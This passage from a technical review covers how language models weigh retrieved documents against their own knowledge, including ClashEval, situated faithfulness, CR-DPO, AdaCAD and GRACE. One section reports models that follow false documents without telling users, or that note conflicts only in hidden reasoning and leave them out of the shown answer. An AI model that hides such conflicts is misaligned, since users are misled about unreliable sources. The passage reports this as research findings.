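| GPT-4o | Raw probability | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | Percentile | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 53.9% | 31.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Raw probability | 59.6% | 25.3% | 5.6% |
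| GPT-3.5 | Percentile | 70.1% | 11.0% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3 | None | 50.0% | 26.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 | Raw probability | 55.6% | 23.5% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3 | Percentile | 64.9% | 11.1% | 18.8% |

Both rules improved accuracy for all three models, and the percentile rule improved it more. It replaced many document-based answers with answers from the model's memory, so Wu and colleagues checked whether it replaced the right ones. They replaced GPT-4o's answers with its closed-book answers at random until it wrongly relied on memory 8.5% of the time, the same rate as under the percentile rule. Accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 75.4% for the rule. The published rates imply closer to 60% for random replacement, but the gap is large either way, which shows that token probabilities help identify which answers to replace.

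The rules need two answers per question and access to token probabilities.

### Testing the probabilities for calibration

Percentiles only rank answers, so the percentile rule that ClashEval calls "calibrated" depends on discrimination rather than calibration. Readers can check calibration directly in the paper's appendix, which lists the mean closed-book probability beside the share of closed-book answers that were right.

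| Domain | GPT-4o: probability | GPT-4o: accuracy | Llama 3: probability | Llama 3: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 0.818 | 0.578 | 0.793 | 0.317 |
| Locations | 0.877 | 0.575 | 0.853 | 0.290 |
| Names | 0.847 | 0.445 | 0.770 | 0.165 |
| News | 0.469 | 0.088 | 0.608 | 0.071 |
| Sports records | 0.498 | 0.628 | 0.757 | 0.377 |
| Years | 0.773 | 0.540 | 0.720 | 0.160 |
| All | 0.675 | 0.467 | 0.732 | 0.228 |

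Overall, GPT-4o's probabilities were about 21 points too high and Llama 3's about 50. The true gaps are slightly wider, because each question seems to be counted once for every version of its document in the bottom row's probabilities. Counting each question only once would give probabilities of about 0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for Llama 3.

GPT-4o was underconfident on sports records, however, with a mean probability 13 points below its accuracy. A time or distance has several digits and can be written in more than one format, which may spread the model's probability over many tokens even when its answer is correct.

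GPT-4o was much more confident about names than about sports records, but it was right about names much less often. This is worse than ordinary overconfidence because a single adjustment that lowers every probability while preserving their order can't fix it. Percentiles taken over all the domains together can't fix it either, since they also preserve the order. An operator would need a separate adjustment for each type of question, and labelled examples to fit each one.

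How well d is calibrated also depends on the context prior, as it does for any confidence measured after reading. GPT-4o answered correctly 94.1% of the time when the document was right, so a probability of 0.97 would be slightly too high in a collection with no errors, but far too high in one where half the pages were false.

### What percentile matching assumes about documents

Converting both probabilities to percentiles removes any overall difference between the sources. The average percentile is 50 for both memory and the document, however often each is right, so the rule favors neither overall. Based on the published rates, GPT-4o kept its closed-book answer in between 42% and 48% of the scored conflicts under the percentile rule, compared with 18% without it.

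This works for a score in which exactly half of the conflicts have a correct document. Wu and colleagues warn that their dataset contains far more errors than ordinary retrieval would return, and that its bias rates don't describe normal use. The gains from their rules don't describe normal use either.

The next table estimates how often GPT-4o would choose the wrong source if a different share of the documents were correct. The estimates reweight the published rates for each kind of conflict, assuming those rates would stay the same, and exclude answers that match neither source.

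| Conflicts where the document is right | Unaided | Raw probability | Percentile | Always follow the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.5% | 23.7% | 19.2% | 50% |
| 75% | 18.3% | 16.2% | 18.1% | 25% |
| 90% | 9.8% | 11.6% | 17.4% | 10% |
| 95% | 6.9% | 10.1% | 17.2% | 5% |

The percentile rule stops helping when about 75% of the documents in conflicts are right, and the raw rule stops helping at about 83%. When 90% are right, the percentile rule makes nearly twice as many wrong choices as GPT-4o does unaided. Recomputing the percentiles on the new collection wouldn't solve this, because the average percentile would still be 50 for both sources.

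The relevant share is the share of conflicts in which the document is right. If the model knows the subject well, this is lower than the share of all documents that are right. Suppose 95% of pages are right, the model is right from memory on 90% of questions, and their errors are independent. Only the document is right on 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of questions, and only memory is right on 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. The document is therefore right in only about 68% of these conflicts, and the percentile rule would still help a little. If the model were right from memory on half the questions, the share would be 95%, and the rule would do considerable harm.

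### Later results on the benchmark

ClashEval's questions are fixed, so they become outdated. Its news questions come from March 2024, and GPT-4o could answer only 8.8% of them from memory, but a model with later training data may be able to answer many more. *FutureBench* (2026), a newer conflict benchmark, adds questions about new events over time.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested the token-probability rule, apparently in its raw form, on two newer models. They used 10,942 ClashEval records, each pairing a question with one version of its document. In 89% of the records, the document had been altered. They scored each method as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with 0 for declining to answer. In the "single prompt" method, the prompt includes the document and states that neither the document nor the model's own knowledge is automatically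 authoritative.

| Model | Method | Unaltered documents | Altered documents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single prompt | 75.3 | −55.0 | −40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Token-probability rule | 76.6 | −72.9 | −55.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Memory only | −39.1 | −38.2 | −38.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Single prompt | 84.6 | −71.7 | −53.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Token-probability rule | 87.8 | −65.1 | −47.7 |
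| Qwen3.5 35B | Memory only | −44.2 | −42.8 | −43.0 |

The totals are so low partly because these records include the many cases where neither source is right, which the original scores leave out.

The rule scored higher than the single prompt with Qwen but lower with Llama. With the single prompt, Llama declined to answer about 20% of the questions with altered documents and got about 13% right. If the rule answered every question, its score of −72.9 would also mean about 13% right, so it may have scored lower mainly because it answered when it should have declined.

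For both models, ignoring the documents and answering from memory scored higher overall than the rule, as expected when 89% of the documents are false. A method by Pham Van and Tran that takes the context prior as an explicit input scored higher still, at −29.1 with Llama and −22.5 with Qwen. But the rule outscored memory by more than 100 points on unaltered documents, and it would overtake memory overall if more than about 23% of the documents were unaltered for Llama, or about 14% for Qwen.

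## Letting the model reason about which source to trust

ClashEval's rules choose between two answers by comparing only their probabilities, not the reasons either answer might be wrong. Suppose a model correctly answers from memory that posting a letter costs 78 cents, but the retriever finds a news story about a rise to 82 cents. The model may give 82 cents the higher probability. If it wrote out its reasoning, it might take into account that the regulator still had to approve the rise.

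Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, compared this kind of reasoning with fixed rules. They call the goal *situated faithfulness*, which means answering correctly whether or not the document in the prompt is right. To measure it, they asked every question twice, once with a true document and once with a false one, and averaged the two accuracies:

SF = (A_true + A_false) / 2

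A_true can reach 100%. A_false should be no higher than closed-book accuracy, because a false document doesn't supply the right answer. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly from memory can therefore average at most (100 + 60) / 2 = 80%. It would score 60% by ignoring every document and about 50% by copying every document.

Accuracy can exceed this ceiling. On ClashEval questions, GPT-4o mini was right 20.0% of the time from memory and 25.3% of the time when given false documents and a prompt that warned about them. Some of the altered pages probably contained clues to the right answer, as the page about "Simpsonsopolis" did.

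### Six question sets, one with human errors

The test used 300 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA, ClashEval and FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. For three of these datasets, GPT-4o wrote the false documents by altering true ones.

The sixth set, RedditQA, uses mistakes that people made in Reddit posts. GPT-4o picked out claims that looked wrong or doubtful and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. Human annotators then checked the questions and answers against authoritative sources, which left 226 questions, 176 of them for testing. One poster claimed that Australia permanently resettles 80,000 refugees a year, when the usual figure in the 2010s was between 10,000 and 20,000.

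The errors are real, but GPT-4o selected them, so they aren't a random sample of what people get wrong online. The set may leave out errors that GPT-4o would have classified as true.

### Fixed rules and self-guided reasoning

In *rule-based confidence reasoning*, the model writes a closed-book answer and a context answer, and a fixed rule determines which to use based on a confidence signal. The simplest rule keeps the closed-book answer if its probability is above a threshold, such as 0.5, and otherwise uses the context answer. Other rules use the probability of the context answer, the model's judgment of whether one of the sources is correct, or ClashEval's token probability correction.

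In *self-guided confidence reasoning*, the model makes the choice itself. Huang and colleagues tried two versions:

- **Explicit:** the model receives the document and both answers. It explains what its closed-book answer is based on, checks the document against those facts, and then chooses.
- **Implicit:** the prompt warns that the document may be untrustworthy and asks only for a final answer. The question comes before the document.

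The table shows the average score over the six sets. "Plain retrieval" means a prompt that tells the model to use the document. The self-guided score for GPT-4o is calculated from its reported gain of 24.2 points.

| Model | Memory only | Plain retrieval | Best rule | Best self-guided version | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8 | 53.9 | 74.3 | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 51.7 | 66.9 | 69.5 | 79.5 |
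| Llama 3 8B | 47.4 | 51.0 | 58.7 | 55.7 | 73.7 |

Self-guided reasoning gained 24.2 points over plain retrieval with GPT-4o and 17.8 with GPT-4o mini. But plain retrieval is a very weak baseline, because half of the documents are false and the models copied most of them. GPT-4o would have gained 16.9 points by ignoring every document. Compared with the best rule, self-guided reasoning gained only 3.8 points with GPT-4o and 2.6 with GPT-4o mini, and it did worse than the rule with Llama.

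The threshold on closed-book confidence was the best rule for all three models. Their confidence in the context answer was much less useful. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.86 for closed-book confidence, depending on the question set, and between 0.42 and 0.64 for confidence in the context answer.

Recalibrating the probabilities helped the threshold rule about as much as tuning the threshold did. With Llama, tuning the threshold on labelled questions raised the average score from 58.7% to 60.6%. Recalibrating with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises, gave 60.8%.

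But a higher score doesn't always mean better self-knowledge. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to judge whether its own answers were right. On ClashEval questions, which it wasn't trained on, it labelled 99% of its wrong answers and 88% of its right answers as wrong. Its situated faithfulness still rose from 35.0% to 50.0%, because it rejected nearly all its closed-book answers and so copied the document's answer nearly every time.

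### When most documents are right

Situated faithfulness gives true and false documents equal weight, so it has the same limitation as ClashEval's score. The next table shows GPT-4o mini's average accuracy with each kind of document, along with estimates of its accuracy if 90% of documents were true. The estimates assume that accuracy with each kind would stay the same.

| Method | True document | False document | Half true | 90% true |
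|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 93.3 | 10.1 | 51.7 | 85.0 |
| Threshold on closed-book confidence | 81.4 | 52.5 | 66.9 | 78.5 |
| Implicit self-guided | 91.6 | 46.2 | 68.9 | 87.1 |
| Explicit self-guided | 87.1 | 51.9 | 69.5 | 83.5 |

The explicit version scores best when half the documents are true, but it falls behind plain retrieval once about 87% are true. The implicit version stays ahead of plain retrieval until about 96% are true, because it rarely rejects a true document. It also takes less compute because it generates only one short answer, so it looks like the better choice for an ordinary document collection.

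The threshold rule does worst at 90%, but an operator could raise the threshold to suit a more reliable collection. A self-guided system has no threshold to adjust, though its operator could state the context prior in the prompt and would then have to test whether the model gave it the right weight.

### Training on reasoning for both sides

When given false documents, Llama 3 8B was much less accurate with explicit reasoning than with the threshold rule (34.0% versus 64.6% on TriviaQA). Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to weak reasoning, and they developed a training method, CR-DPO, to improve the model's reasoning.

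The method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts, making the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. In CR-DPO, the model writes both texts itself:

1. The model answers a question from memory. If the answer is wrong, the researchers pair it with a true document, and if it is right, with a false one.
2. They tell the model which source is right and ask it to explain why. This explanation is the preferred reasoning path.
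3. They tell the model the opposite and again ask for an explanation. This is the rejected path.
4. They train the model on the pair, with an extra term in the loss that keeps the preferred path likely in its own right.

Suppose the model answers 73 cents from memory and the document correctly gives 78. The preferred path might include the argument that postal prices tend to rise, so the model's figure could be out of date. The rejected path would conclude that 73 cents is right, perhaps on the grounds that the document describes a different class of mail. Both could sound reasonable, so the model has to learn which kinds of argument tend to lead to the right source.

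The training data used about 17,900 questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA and RedditQA. The best version, which used two pairs of paths per question, raised Llama's average score to 62.4%, from 53.5% when it reasoned explicitly without this training.

This is only 1.6 points above the threshold rule with recalibrated probabilities, which needed at most 100 labelled questions per set. CR-DPO had no clear advantage on the two sets left out of training. It scored 49.7% on FreshQA and 49.8% on ClashEval, while the recalibrated rule scored 51.0% and 49.7%. The rule had the advantage of labelled questions from those two sets, but even plain retrieval scored 49.4% on ClashEval.

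### Better confidence, or a check against related facts?

Self-guided reasoning could help because the model becomes better at judging its own answers, and also because it compares the document with other things it knows. A threshold on closed-book confidence doesn't involve that comparison, so for any given question it leads to the same choice whether the document is true or false.

One of the paper's examples shows how such a comparison can fail. The question was which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years, and the false document named Philadelphia. Llama correctly recalled that Richard J. Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, which answers the question. But it reasoned that it had no information about a Daley who was mayor elsewhere, and accepted Philadelphia. After CR-DPO training, it used the same dates to reject the document.

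Two more tests suggest that the trained model was checking facts. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama to choose an answer without writing out its reasoning, the average score fell by 7.5 points. They also replaced the false Reddit posts with a single false sentence, which has no suspicious style or inconsistent details to show that it is false. The trained model was still right on 76.7% of the questions, the same as its closed-book accuracy.

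The results for GPT-4o mini are harder to explain this way. The implicit version writes no reasoning, yet its average score was only 0.6 points below the explicit version's. Much of its resistance to false documents came from the order of the prompt. Putting the question before the document instead of after it raised accuracy with false documents from 33.3% to 48.0% on TriviaQA and from 46.0% to 78.8% on RedditQA. The order doesn't change what the model knows or what the document contains, so this gain isn't evidence of better confidence or a careful check.

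A cleaner test would count how often a model keeps its own answer when shown the false document but switches to the true document's answer when shown that one for the same question. Huang and colleagues asked every question with both kinds of document, but they report only the average accuracy for each kind.

The model also needs relevant knowledge to check a page. Without it, the model may judge the page by how detailed it is, though false pages can be detailed too. The explicit prompt encourages judging by detail with a worked example in which the model has no knowledge of a French politician named Paul Caillaud and accepts a page partly because of its specific details. On RedditQA, untrained Llama's accuracy with false documents was 43.8% when they were the original posts and 34.7% when they were encyclopedia-style pages with invented citations. CR-DPO largely removed this weakness, scoring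 71.6% and 72.2%.

### When the user wants the document's answer

Situated faithfulness counts every false answer as an error, but a user may want to know what a document contains even if the document is wrong. For example, someone checking an old invoice might need the postage from an out-of-date price list. If the model gave the current price instead, its answer would be true but wouldn't help them check the invoice.

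In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested how GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters handle the same conflict under different instructions. For each model, they selected questions on which it consistently accepted one answer and rejected another. The model then read a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly.

When told to ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 gave its own answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly. When the model was told to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its own answer than if the passage agreed. So even when told which source to use, the model still relied too much on the passage in the first task and too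 little in the second.

Making a model trust the passage more can't help both when it should use the passage and when it should ignore it. Sun and colleagues added explanations to the plausible contradictions, arguing for the passage's answer. With Mistral 7B, this raised accuracy from 28.5% to 42.2% when the task was to use only the passage, but lowered it from 18.4% to 6.4% when the task was to ignore the passage.

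Sometimes the best response includes both the model's own answer and the passage's. In another task, the prompt told models to combine their own knowledge with a passage that might be unreliable, and a fully correct response had to list both answers. Mistral 7B never listed both with plausible contradictions and did so only 9.4% of the time with implausible ones.

The same problem affects language models that grade answers. In a check of 50 responses, GPT-4o's grades agreed with human grades less (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79) than two people's grades agreed with each other (0.90). In one case, a passage correctly stated that people can treat some toothaches at home, but recommended motor oil as a remedy. GPT-4o marked a response based on this passage as incorrect because of the dangerous advice, although the response matched the reference answer of "yes".

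These results show that a system needs information about whether the user wants the true answer, the document's answer or both, and no confidence signal can provide it. They don't show that reasoning about sources is a bad idea.

### Telling the user about the conflict

A model can choose the right source without telling the user that the other one contradicted it. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five newer models disclose such conflicts: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

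They used multiple-choice questions about health, economics and psychology, along with questions from two existing conflict benchmarks. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. Each model then read a text supporting a wrong answer, wrote a justification of two to four sentences, and chose an option. Another model, Opus 4.8, judged whether the tested model had explicitly noted a conflict with what it already knew, either in its justification or in the preceding reasoning.

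Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses flagged it. The models usually chose the document's wrong answer on every question set except FaithEval, whose false claims are easier to recognise. They followed the document most often on the psychology questions, where they also flagged the fewest conflicts.

GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek noted them much more often in their reasoning than in the justification, so a user who saw only the final response would miss many of them. Claude noted them more often in the justification. Huang and colleagues' explicit prompt could create a similar gap, because it asks for a last line containing only the final answer. An application that displayed just that line would hide any conflict the model had found. The application could instead show both answers, or pass them to a separate, calibrated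 selector.

Every model was more likely to keep its own answer when it flagged the conflict with the document. In the most common failure, which Luo and colleagues call *silent adoption*, the model follows the document without mentioning the conflict. In *flagged adoption*, most visible in Gemini and Qwen, the model mentions the conflict but still follows the document.

A second experiment replaced the multiple-choice format with realistic requests. One false article recommended draining the chest cavity of a patient with a stab wound, when the patient's symptoms called for draining fluid from around the heart. The user asked for help adding the article to personal study notes (low stakes) or to an emergency department's treatment protocol (high stakes).

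Only GPT-5.4 and Claude complied less often when the stakes were high. GPT-5.4 usually carried out the request but corrected the false claim more often than any other model. Claude refused more often and was less likely to flag the conflict when it did comply. The experiment included no system prompt or request for warnings, so it measures default behaviour. A prompt like the one in the implicit self-guided method might get models to disclose the conflict more often.

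Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to question. But the same five models rated the documents' plausibility, so a low rating may partly reflect that they had already recognised the claim as false.

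## Why disagreement cannot show which source is right: GRACE

A model that detects a conflict with a document still has to choose an answer. In a preprint from October 2026, Pham Van and Tran argue that the size of the disagreement can show that a conflict exists but not which source is wrong. A method called AdaCAD gives a document more weight when it changes the model's predictions a lot, because the document may contain information the model lacks. Pham Van and Tran's system also uses the context prior, written π.

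### When an answer is worth giving

A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention 0. If an answer has probability q of being right, giving it earns on average

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

This is positive only when q is above 1/2, so the best policy is to give the most probable answer if it passes that threshold and otherwise abstain. The threshold depends on the scoring. If a wrong answer lost three points instead of one, the threshold would be 3/4.

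The rule requires calibrated probabilities. A ranking can show that 78 cents is more likely to be right than 73 cents, but not whether either answer is more likely right than wrong. Scores in these experiments are again the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

### One question with four contexts

Pham Van and Tran built GRACE, a benchmark that keeps the question fixed and changes only the context, which is a small set of facts from Wikidata. One question is what award John Steinbeck received.

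| State | What the context contains | Answer it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The original facts | Nobel Prize in Literature |
| Broken | One fact needed for the answer is missing | None |
| Wrong branch | A false fact replaces the right one | Alabama Hall of Fame |
| Competing | The right fact and the false one | Both |

The model's closed-book answer to a question is the same in all four states, so any difference in score comes from the context. The development set has 675 questions, each of which appears in all four states. Pham Van and Tran ran 13 methods on it with Qwen3.5 35B and Llama 3.1 8B, though some methods ran only on Llama. From memory alone, Qwen was right on 43.4% of questions and wrong on 44.6%.

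### Why no fixed rule suits every collection

Suppose a method treats its sources the same way in every deployment. If it scores S(1) on right contexts and S(0) on false ones, its score when a share π of contexts is right is

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

This is a straight line in π. It assumes deployments differ only in how many contexts are right, not in what right and false contexts look like.

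The next table applies the formula to two methods with Qwen. The plain reader is a single prompt that lets the model use both sources. Astute RAG relies more on passages that the model writes from memory. The 0% row shows measured scores on wrong-branch contexts, and the 100% row shows measured scores on clean contexts. The other rows are calculated from these two.

| Contexts that are right | Plain reader | Astute RAG | Better of the two |
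|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −63.9 | −8.4 | −8.4 |
| 25% | −30.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 75% | 36.9 | 28.0 | 36.9 |
| 100% | 70.5 | 40.1 | 70.5 |

The lines cross at about 65%. The last column follows the flatter line up to that point and the steeper one after it, so it is convex. If an operator has two collections that receive equally many queries, one with 25% right contexts and the other with 75%, using Astute RAG for both would score 15.9 on average, while choosing the better method for each would score 20.3. Knowing the prior would therefore gain the operator 4.4 points.

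The best achievable score over all rules is convex for the same reason and never lies below any fixed rule's line. This is nearly true by definition, since someone who knows π can always pick the best rule for that π. The theorem doesn't show how large the gain is.

### Prior odds and evidence

Within a conflict, Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence about the particular case, E:

P(context right | E) / P(memory right | E) = [P(context right) / P(memory right)] × [P(E | context right) / P(E | memory right)]

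Suppose the model remembers a postage price of 73 cents, a page in the context gives 78 cents, and exactly one is right. The page has no date and may describe a different class of mail, so the evidence favours memory by 6 to 1. In a deployment where the prior odds in such conflicts favour the context by 4 to 1, the posterior odds for the context are 4/6, so memory has a 60% chance of being right and the best answer is 73 cents. With the same evidence in a deployment where the prior odds are 9 to 1, the posterior odds are 9/6, so the context has a 60% chance of being right and the best answer changes to 78 cents.

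Both sources can also be wrong. If the final odds that context, memory or neither is right were 4 to 6 to 5, memory would be the most likely to be right but would have only a 40% chance, so the system should abstain.

The prior odds in this formula cover only documents that conflict with the model's answer. As the calculation for ClashEval showed, a collection in which 95% of pages are right may be right in only about 68% of conflicts, because many of the right pages match the model's answer and so cause no conflict. That lowers the odds from 19:1 to about 2:1.

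### Turning disagreement into a weight

AdaCAD builds on context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence* to stop models from ignoring documents. In their example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model still answers that Argentina has won two.

CAD computes the next token's probability with the document, p_doc, and without it, p_mem. It then chooses tokens in proportion to

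p_doc × (p_doc / p_mem)^α

The fraction is large for tokens that the document makes more likely, and the weight α sets how strongly CAD favours them. At α = 0, the model decodes as usual. Shi and colleagues used α = 1 for knowledge conflicts.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, found that a fixed weight did harm when the document agreed with the model's memory. With Llama 3 70B, CAD cut accuracy on such cases from 88.2% to 64.0%. AdaCAD therefore sets α separately for each token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions:

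JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions' probabilities, weighted by the first distribution. With natural logarithms, the JSD is 0 when the distributions are identical and about 0.693 when they share no tokens.

This invented example treats each price as one token. AdaCAD uses the JSD between the first two rows, about 0.15, as its weight.

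| | 73 cents | 78 cents | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the page | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| With the page, ordinary decoding | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| With the page, AdaCAD | 36% | 58% | 7% |
| With the page, CAD | 3% | 97% | 1% |

Both methods switch the answer from 73 to 78 cents, which is an improvement if the page is right. Suppose instead that the model correctly remembers 78 cents, and the page is the news story about the rejected rise to 82 cents. The percentages could be the same, with 78 and 82 as the column headings. AdaCAD would then compute the same weight and change the correct answer of 78 cents to 82.

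*AdaCAD* tested cases where the document and the model's memory conflicted and cases where they agreed. The tests couldn't reveal this problem, because the document's answer counted as right in both kinds of case. On NQSwap, where the two conflict, AdaCAD raised accuracy from 51.6% to 62.8%. Where they agreed, it scored 86.4%, close to ordinary decoding. Wang and colleagues kept the method from pushing the model too hard toward the document when there is no conflict. But like CAD, which Shi and colleagues intended for trusted documents, AdaCAD wasn't designed to detect a false document.

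### What the argument assumes

The JSD is symmetric, meaning that JSD(P, Q) = JSD(Q, P), so exchanging the two distributions leaves the weight unchanged. Pham Van and Tran turn this idea into a theorem about rules that use such a number to choose between the context answer, the closed-book answer and abstaining. Let c be the chance that the context is right in a conflict and m the chance that memory is. If the number is statistically independent of which source is right, the rule's average score on conflicts is

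(2c − 1) · g_c + (2m − 1) · g_m

where g_c and g_m are the shares of conflicts in which it gives the context answer and the closed-book answer. With c = 0.6 and m = 0.3, this is 0.2 · g_c − 0.4 · g_m, and the maximum comes from always following the context. No rule based on the divergence can do better than the best of three constant policies: always the context, always memory, or always abstaining.

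The argument depends on the independence assumption, which symmetry doesn't guarantee. Suppose a model is confident only when it is right. Its predictions would change more when a false page contradicts a correct memory than when a correct page replaces a vague guess, so a large divergence would be evidence that the memory is right. Whether real models behave like this has to be tested.

The theorem also doesn't cover every method of this kind. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes CoCoA, which adds two further signals: how much the context changes the model's entropy, and how clearly the predictions with the context favour one token. These could give some evidence of which source is right, because their values change if the distributions with and without the context are swapped. But in ClashEval, models often gave high probability to answers they had copied from false pages,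 so the second signal may be unreliable.

### Testing AdaCAD's weight

Pham Van and Tran recorded AdaCAD's weight at the first answer token with Llama. When the context was false, the weight averaged 0.375 if the model's closed-book answer was right and 0.367 if it was wrong, a difference well within chance. With Qwen, both averages were 0.169.

The weight was higher with the false version of a context than with the correct version in 68% of the Llama comparisons, so, like the conflict probes, it can detect a contradiction to some extent. But it was no higher or lower when memory was the better source.

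This test is incomplete because both groups had false contexts. To choose a source, a system has to distinguish a false context that contradicts a correct memory from a correct context that contradicts a false memory. The test didn't compare those two cases, so its figures of 0.375 and 0.367 support the independence assumption but don't fully establish it.

The next table covers the 267 questions that Llama answered correctly from memory, when the context was false.

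| Outcome | AdaCAD | CAD | Plain reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 69.7% | 47.9% | 19.9% |
| Right answer | 12.7% | 11.2% | 12.0% |
| No answer | 17.6% | 40.8% | 68.2% |

CAD gave fewer wrong answers than AdaCAD, even though its weight of 1 is always larger than AdaCAD's, which can't exceed 0.693. This counts against Pham Van and Tran's conclusion that amplifying the context turned abstentions into wrong answers. The plain reader's prompt also included an instruction to abstain if neither source supported an answer, whereas CAD and AdaCAD used the question-answering prompts from *AdaCAD*. Running those prompts with α = 0 would show how much of the difference comes from the decoding.

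The link between the weight and errors also depends on how one measures the weight. When Pham Van and Tran divided the false contexts into thirds by the weight at the first token, AdaCAD's score fell from −38.2 in the lowest third to −79.1 in the highest. The trend disappeared when they averaged the weight over all tokens instead.

When the scores are separated by state, AdaCAD scored 66.8 on clean contexts with Llama, the highest of any method, compared with 55.7 for the plain reader. But on wrong-branch contexts, it scored −61.5, compared with −19.1 for the plain reader.

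### Writing down what the model knows

If disagreement can't identify the better source, a system needs evidence about each source. Pham Van and Tran's system gets evidence about the model's memory by having the model write down what it knows before it answers:

1. **Knowledge notes.** The model reads the question and the context, then writes up to eight short facts that confirm, contradict or add to the context. It does this six times, and the system counts how many runs produce each note.
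2. **Confidence for each note.** A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true, using the count and other features. The system turns this into a phrase such as "I believe", with stronger wording for notes that seem useful for the question.
3. **Two-voiced answer.** The model reads the notes with the unaltered context and separately states what the context says and what it knows. For Steinbeck, it gives the Alabama Hall of Fame as the provided answer and the Nobel Prize as its own.
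4. **Selection.** A second trained classifier, the selector, gives each candidate answer a probability of being right. The system adjusts these for the context prior and returns the best candidate if its probability exceeds 1/2.

Pham Van and Tran trained the selector on data with a context prior of π₀ = 0.25. For a deployment with prior π, the system multiplies the odds of each answer that comes from the context by

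[π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Suppose the selector gives the context answer a 30% chance of being right and the closed-book answer 60%, leaving 10% for neither. If π is 0.5, the multiplier is 3, and the context answer rises to 56%. The system leaves the closed-book answer at 60% and picks it. But if only one answer can be right, raising one answer's probability should lower the other's. The exact calculation gives 56% for the context answer and 37.5% for the closed-book answer, so the system picks the less likely answer. Pham Van and Tran acknowledge that their adjustment errs toward the closed-book answer.

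### Results on GRACE

With π = 0.25, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama. The best existing method with Qwen, which samples several answers and has the model pick the most consistent, scored 29.4. With Llama, the best existing method was the plain reader, which scored 27.5.

Pham Van and Tran also mixed clean and wrong-branch contexts in different proportions and set π to the true share of clean ones. With Qwen, the system beat the best baseline by 25.7 points when 10% of contexts were clean and by 21.3 points when half were. At 90%, its lead was 3.5 points and no longer statistically significant. With Llama, it led by 10.7 points at 10% and by 4.4 points at 50%.

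The ablations show where the gains come from.

| Version | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 45.3 | 35.0 |
| One run of notes instead of six | 41.6 | 31.7 |
| Every note worded as confident | 38.3 | 25.7 |
| No selector | 35.6 | 26.1 |
| No notes | 23.6 | 20.6 |
| Plain reader | 22.6 | 27.5 |

Removing the notes hurt performance the most. Without them, the system did little better than the plain reader with Qwen and worse with Llama. The notes matter most when the context is false. On false contexts for questions that Qwen could answer from memory, the plain reader was right 8.2% of the time and the full system 67.0%. Most of the gain therefore comes from getting the model to state what it knows rather than from the prior. On the equal mix of four states, varying π between 0.1 and 0.5 changed the total score by only about two points.

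The two-voiced answer also warns users. With false contexts, the plain reader using Qwen gave a wrong answer without warning on 69.2% of questions, compared with 11.1% for the system. However, the system raised false alarms, reporting a conflict on 12.7% of clean contexts. It also took 5.2 seconds per question, compared with 0.07 for the plain reader.

These results probably overstate how well the system would work elsewhere. Pham Van and Tran developed it on these questions and trained its two classifiers on others of the same kind, while most baselines had no training on GRACE. No independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

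The errors are also artificial. One context names Vladimir Lenin as the writer of *The Double Helix*, and the generator inserted George Washington as the false answer in 15% of the wrong-branch contexts. Leaving out those 15% hardly changed the scores, but a real collection is more likely to contain outdated information, such as last year's price, than an error as implausible as the one about Lenin.

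### Results on other questions

Pham Van and Tran fixed their hypotheses in advance for a test on ClashEval, where 89% of the documents were altered. They added the final version of the selector after registering the test but before reading any results.

| Model | Method | Unaltered documents | Altered documents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | System, π = 0.25 | 83.2 | −36.1 | −22.5 |
| Qwen | Astute RAG | 57.8 | −32.5 | −22.2 |
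| Llama | System, π = 0.25 | 44.8 | −38.6 | −29.1 |
| Llama | AdaCAD | 78.9 | −67.0 | −50.4 |
| Llama | GenRead | −9.1 | −9.5 | −9.5 |

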